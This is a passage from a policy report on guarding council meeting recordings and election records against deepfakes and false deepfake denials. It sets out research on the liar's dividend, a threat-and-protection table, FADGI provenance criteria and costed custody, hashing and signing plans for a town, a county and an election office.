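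The video result is reassuring, but the experiments took place before realistic video tools were widely available, and the one significant gain came in the later test, just after an election. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In early 2024, 182 people in a German-language sample, mostly students, watched genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Those who then read a false claim that it was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against about 3.0 for those who read an apology. Those who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

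The comparison exaggerates the benefit of lying because the apology admitted the misconduct, and a politician who apologises for being drunk at work will look worse than one who says nothing. The study shows that a deepfake claim can make people doubt real video, which is the more worrying effect, but it doesn't measure how much more a politician gains by lying than by staying silent. Neither study tested audio, the medium in the Fouts and Bass cases, and people in the 1,783-person study did no better than chance at judging audio.

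Schiff and colleagues conclude that if people disbelieve a politician who calls a real video fake, they may also disbelieve one who truthfully calls a forgery fake. Because both politicians make the same denial, an honest official needs evidence that a lying one could not produce.

### How a published record limits false denials

The record provides evidence of what someone said at a council meeting. If Abbott says that AI created his remark, he has to explain why the same words are in a file whose hash every councillor received by email at 21:51 on the night of the meeting.

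There is some evidence that corrections work. Another experiment by the researchers who ran the American study found that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's gain. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested forgeries on 2,085 participants. Fake videos of scandals did substantial damage to reputations, fake text did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Neither experiment tested the effect of a clerk publishing a hash. A reporter who watches the passage and says what is in it will probably persuade more people than the hash, but the hash gives the reporter a reason to trust the file.

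Publishing can also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings that the council didn't make. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. In the example of 1,000 recordings, 810 genuine items and 20 fakes pass, so a denier can point to a 2.4 per cent chance that any one of them is fake. If public bodies sign 810 of the 900 genuine recordings, and people can check those directly, only 90 genuine recordings remain unsigned. Of these, 81 pass the detector, alongside the same 20 fakes. The chance that an unsigned recording that passed the detector is fake then rises to about 20 per cent, even though the recording itself hasn't changed.

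The harm falls on the resident who filmed a councillor with a phone. A council can reduce it by following the same procedure for genuine clips. When a resident's video of a meeting matches the master file, the clerk should say so on the same page and as quickly as she would report a forgery, particularly when the clip embarrasses the council.

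## Choose a combination of measures for a given budget

Most measures that protect a council's records take staff time but very little money. But a small council can't start everything at once, and some of the expensive measures protect against less than the cheap ones. The order should depend on which threats each measure works against.

### Six threats, three kinds of protection

In the table below, "stops" means the protection prevents the harm, "detects" means someone who checks will notice the forgery, and "helps prove" means the protection gives the council evidence to show other people.

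| Threat | Law of evidence | Custody practice | Cryptographic provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clip | Helps prove: witnesses can contradict it in court | Detects: if it claims to show a recorded meeting | Does nothing: there is no original to compare |
| Edited clip | Helps prove: the jury can hear the full passage | Detects: the master file has different words | Detects: unless the forger strips the signature |
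| Impostor in a live meeting | Does nothing: no judge is there | Does nothing: the file preserves his words | Does nothing: the signature covers him too |
| Insider alters the master file | Does nothing: an honest clerk may vouch for it | Detects: a copy held elsewhere differs | Detects: changes made after the first hash |
| Forged document | Helps prove: a certificate that no such record exists | Helps prove: it isn't on the register | Detects: if residents know to expect a signature |
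| False denial | Stops some: a judge can bar a baseless claim | Helps prove: the log accounts for the file | Helps prove: the words were there that night |

Only one of the 18 combinations stops a forgery, and it works only in court. In all other cases, the measures help the council detect a forgery or respond to it.

None of the three measures helps against an impostor in a live meeting. The defence is to phone the speaker beforehand, which takes a few minutes, so it belongs at the start of any plan.

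Custody practice helps against the other five threats, one more than either alternative. It is weakest against an invented clip of a private conversation, because the council never had a recording to keep.

The record of past failures also suggests starting with custody.

| Kind of protection | Failure in court | Failure in an election |
|---|---|---|
| Law of evidence | Horizon: English courts presumed that the Post Office's computer system worked | Venezuela, 2024: the supreme court endorsed a result that the tally sheets contradicted |
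| Custody practice | *Graham v. State*: Indiana lost a heroin conviction because it couldn't account for the package | Kenya, 2017: missing forms and closed servers. Malawi, 2019: correction fluid. Mesa County, 2021: the clerk let in a stranger |
| Cryptographic provenance | No known case | Arizona's pilot: a genuine signed picture stopped passing checks |

These cases became well known because they were serious, so they don't show how often each kind of protection fails. Venezuela's case was also more a failure of the court than of any rule of evidence. Still, bad custody led courts to annul two national elections. The bottom row is nearly empty because courts and election offices have hardly used signatures, so it isn't evidence that signatures are reliable. Nikon, for example, had to recall its camera certificates.

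### How the three depend on each other

A digital signature is reliable only if the signing key is kept secure. If a town buys a signing certificate but leaves the token in an unlocked drawer, the certificate mainly helps forgers, who could use the token to sign fakes in the town's name.

A custody log helps only if someone with authority is willing to weigh it. American courts weigh such logs, but in Venezuela no institution acted on the opposition's copies of the tally sheets.

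If no one has kept the original recording, a jury may have only a resident's phone clip and a few people's memories.

So a council should do a little of all three before spending much on any one. For cheap cryptographic provenance, the clerk can email a hash to every councillor. This needs no key, so a town can start with it even if nobody there can keep a key secure.

### FADGI's criteria and levels

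FADGI's August draft, the *Tiered Community Recommendations for Content Authenticity and Provenance*, or TCR4CAP, gives institutions a way to see how far they have got. It sets out six criteria, each with four levels. The levels measure how well an organisation does the work, not how advanced its technology is. For the criterion on tampering, a town might climb them like this:

1. **Plan.** The town works out where someone could alter a recording, and which changes are normal, such as adding captions to the access copy.
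2. **Structure.** Checking for changes becomes part of the routine, and a named person deals with a failed check.
3. **Standardize.** Every meeting gets the same treatment, with one hash method and one form of log.
4. **Validate and verify.** The town tests whether all this works and keeps the results, including the failures.

At the fourth level, an institution should be able to say what claim it is testing, what evidence would settle the claim, how it judges that evidence, and what happens if the test fails or gives no clear answer. The table applies these requirements to a council.

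| Criterion | What the council decides first | A test for the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and engagement | Which proofs it needs, and who keeps them | Pick ten recordings at random and look for each one's hash, timestamp and log |
| Tamper evident to tamper resistant | Which changes it must be able to notice | Alter a test file and see whether the next check catches it |
| Metadata binding and granularity | Whether a hash covers a meeting or a ten-second segment | After a move to new storage, match every hash to its recording |
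| AI attribution | Which uses of AI to record | Check that each set of captions names the tool and the reviewer |
| Substantiation | What the public can see | Ask a resident to verify a recording using only the website |
| System interoperability and sustainability | Which vendors and formats it relies on | Export the log and open it in another company's software |

Two details in the AI criterion would help with false denials. FADGI suggests that institutions consider recording that no AI was used on an item, where that is meaningful. A clerk could add such a line to the log for every master file. The draft also distinguishes verified information from information that an identified source only asserts, and a council's public notices should do the same.

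For a town with little money, the most important point in the FADGI draft is that the top level "does not necessarily require external verification". FADGI encourages outside trust services, signatures and watermark detectors where they would strengthen the evidence, but wants the methods to be proportionate to the claim, the risk and the resources. Murray and Sternfeld name institutional capacity as a challenge even for libraries and archives, which have staff trained for this work.

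A council should be a little stricter than the draft, because political opponents may want to attack its records, which isn't true of most museum scans. I don't think it needs to pay a signing company for that, because the emailed hash already gives the proof to people with a reason to expose any tampering by the council.

The framework is a limited guide to spending because it is only at version 0.1 and doesn't rank the criteria or estimate what they would cost to meet. It also covers only records that an institution holds, so a council could reach the top level on all six criteria and still let an impostor speak at a planning hearing.

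### A plan for a town of 20,000

Take a town that records 60 meetings a year. At 4.5 gigabytes for each two-hour master file, that comes to 270 gigabytes a year. The costs below rest on these assumptions:

- The town keeps every recording for four years, so the archive levels off at 1,080 gigabytes, or 1.08 terabytes.
- It already has a recorder, a server with some free space, a website on a .gov address, and part-time help with IT and law.
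- It uses a timestamp server that makes no charge.
- An hour of clerical time costs $46.76 and an hour of IT or legal time costs $78.62. These are national averages for state and local government in March 2026, including benefits, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).
- The hours are estimates. A clerk should time two or three meetings before putting them in a budget.

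| Stage | What the town does | Hours, first year | Hours, later years | Purchases | Cost, first year | Yearly cost once the archive is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This month | Phone checks, hash, timestamp, email and log for each meeting; four-year retention; a procedure for answering fakes | 32 | 20 | None | $1,620 | $940 |
| 2. Within a year | Two drives and a cloud copy; monthly fixity checks; a register of statements; a yearly drill | 48 | 36 | Drives $480; cloud $11, rising to $90 a year | $3,120 | $1,770 |
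| 3. Last | Signed PDFs; posting tests; signed video if the price is right | 22 | 14 | Certificate $579 a year; video signing not included | $1,860 | $1,230 |
| Total | | 102 | 70 | | $6,600 | $3,940 |

That is 33 cents per resident in the first year and 20 cents in later years. Staff time makes up about five-sixths of the first-year cost, so the hourly rate affects the total far more than the price of a disk. With every hour at the higher rate, the first year would cost about $9,100. Average compensation for all state and local government workers was $66.45 an hour in June, four cents more than in March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026).

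#### Stage 1: what costs almost nothing

The town should turn off automatic deletion first, because every later step needs the recording. It should then adopt the routine for each meeting, from the phone checks to the emailed hash. The routine takes 20 minutes and costs about $16 per meeting, which adds up to 20 hours a year. The other 12 hours, eight from the clerk and four from the city attorney, go to writing the retention rule and the procedure for answering a forged clip.

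A town that can afford only one stage should choose this one. It gives the clerk something to compare with a fake and the court a dated hash. Its main weakness is that the server may hold the only full copy.

#### Stage 2: what comes next

Storage has become more expensive because data centres for AI are buying so much of it. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* reported that an average 4-terabyte hard drive cost about $240 in September, twice the price of a year before. One drive holds more than 14 years of this town's recordings. The plan includes two, kept in different buildings, but a town short of money could leave out the second and save about $240.

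The cloud copy is cheap by comparison. Backblaze's *B2 Cloud Storage Pricing* lists $6.95 per terabyte a month, so the full four-year archive costs about $90 a year. Keeping one meeting for four years costs about $1.50, so cost is a weak reason for a council to delete recordings after 30 days. Backblaze raised the price from $6 in May, but even if it doubled, the archive would cost only $90 more a year.

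Backblaze also lets customers download up to three times their stored data each month for free. The town can therefore download the whole archive and recompute every hash, which avoids the usual difficulty of checking files that someone else holds. At 100 megabits a second, the download takes 24 hours, so the town can run it over a weekend.

AWS's Deep Archive service is much cheaper. *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists it at $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, or about $13 a year for this town. But getting a file back takes 12 to 48 hours, too long for a clerk who has promised a finding by noon. AWS also charges for restoring files and bills for at least 180 days of storage, according to its *Amazon S3*. Deep Archive suits an extra copy that the town hopes never to open. It can also lock files against deletion for a set period, which helps protect them from an insider.

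Whichever service the town picks, the finance officer or the county should control the account, and not the IT administrator who runs the server.

The register of statements takes the most time in this stage, 20 hours a year for 120 statements at ten minutes each. The monthly checks take six hours a year in total. The yearly drill takes ten hours, during which staff respond to a mock forgery and test the vendor's export. IT needs about 12 hours at the start to set up the drives, the account and the permissions.

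#### Stage 3: what to buy last

DigiCert's *Document Signing* (2025) lists a certificate for signing PDFs in the town's name at $579 a year. It comes on a USB token and covers 2,000 documents a year, far more than the roughly 180 in the plan. The SSL Store's *DigiCert Document Signing Certificate* offers the same product for $503.73 a year, or $470.15 a year on a three-year term. I would not take the longer term to save about $34 a year while the future of current signature methods is in doubt, since the town might have to replace the certificate early.

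Signed video is harder to buy because a town can't simply order a certificate for Content Credentials. Issuers on C2PA's trust list sell these certificates only for products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, as Shanley (2026) explains in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*. The article appears on the website of DigiCert, which sells a managed signing service as the alternative, but other issuers describe the same restriction. SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* advertises a free certificate with 2,500 timestamps a year, but the offer is for software companies, and applicants need a C2PA conformance record.

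That leaves a vendor's approved product or a managed service, plus a separate identity certificate in the town's name. The table omits their prices because they vary by vendor.

There are good reasons to wait. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, and organisations that bought certificates under it won't be able to sign with them once they expire. In May, more than 120 further companies had told C2PA they were interested in having products assessed, so a buyer in 2027 or 2028 should have much more to choose from.

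Credentials count for more when a device or program adds them at the moment of recording, according to SSL.com, so a town that waits to adopt them can't get the same benefit for old meetings. A hash and timestamp made on the night of each meeting make up for most of this loss. A town can therefore wait unless its existing video vendor already offers signing from an approved product at no extra charge. In that case, it should turn signing on now for everything it publishes.

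### A large county

A county that records 1,000 meetings a year produces 4.5 terabytes of master files each year, or 18 terabytes over four years. Cloud storage for the full archive costs about $1,500 a year. Running the 20-minute routine for every meeting would take 333 hours a year and cost about $15,600.

A county should first buy software that exports, hashes, timestamps and copies each recording automatically. If that cut the clerk's part to five minutes, it would save about $11,700 a year, so the software is worth at most that much annually. Someone has to check the automation, though, because a script that fails silently may leave the county without hashes until somebody looks.

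Separating duties is easier in a county, which probably has an archivist or auditor who can keep the log on another system. Signing also becomes a higher priority, because a county has staff who can guard the key and publishes more files over which to spread the fixed cost. DigiCert's certificate for 5,000 documents lists at $895 a year, only $316 more than the one for 2,000.

A county could also hold copies of its towns' archives. Each full archive would add about $90 a year to the county's storage bill, and the town would get a custodian outside its own clerk's office.

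### An election office

An election office has less time to respond than a council, and its most important records are result sheets rather than meeting recordings. It should change the order in four ways.

1. The public response comes first. Before polling day, staff need a page of plain voting rules that they can update within minutes, and a set of genuine envelopes and ballots to compare with any video, the way Bucks County did.
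2. Copies for rivals come next. The office should publish an image of every result sheet as it arrives and let party observers keep their own copies. Kenya's commission did the first of these in 2022, and its result survived a challenge.
3. Controls on the head of the office come before any purchase of signing tools. Mesa County's failure started with the clerk, so a second person from outside the office should be present whenever anyone opens the voting equipment.
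4. Signed PDFs of notices and results move ahead of most of the work on meeting recordings, because a forged results notice can do its damage in an evening. After Arizona's experience, each signed file also needs a plain hash beside it.
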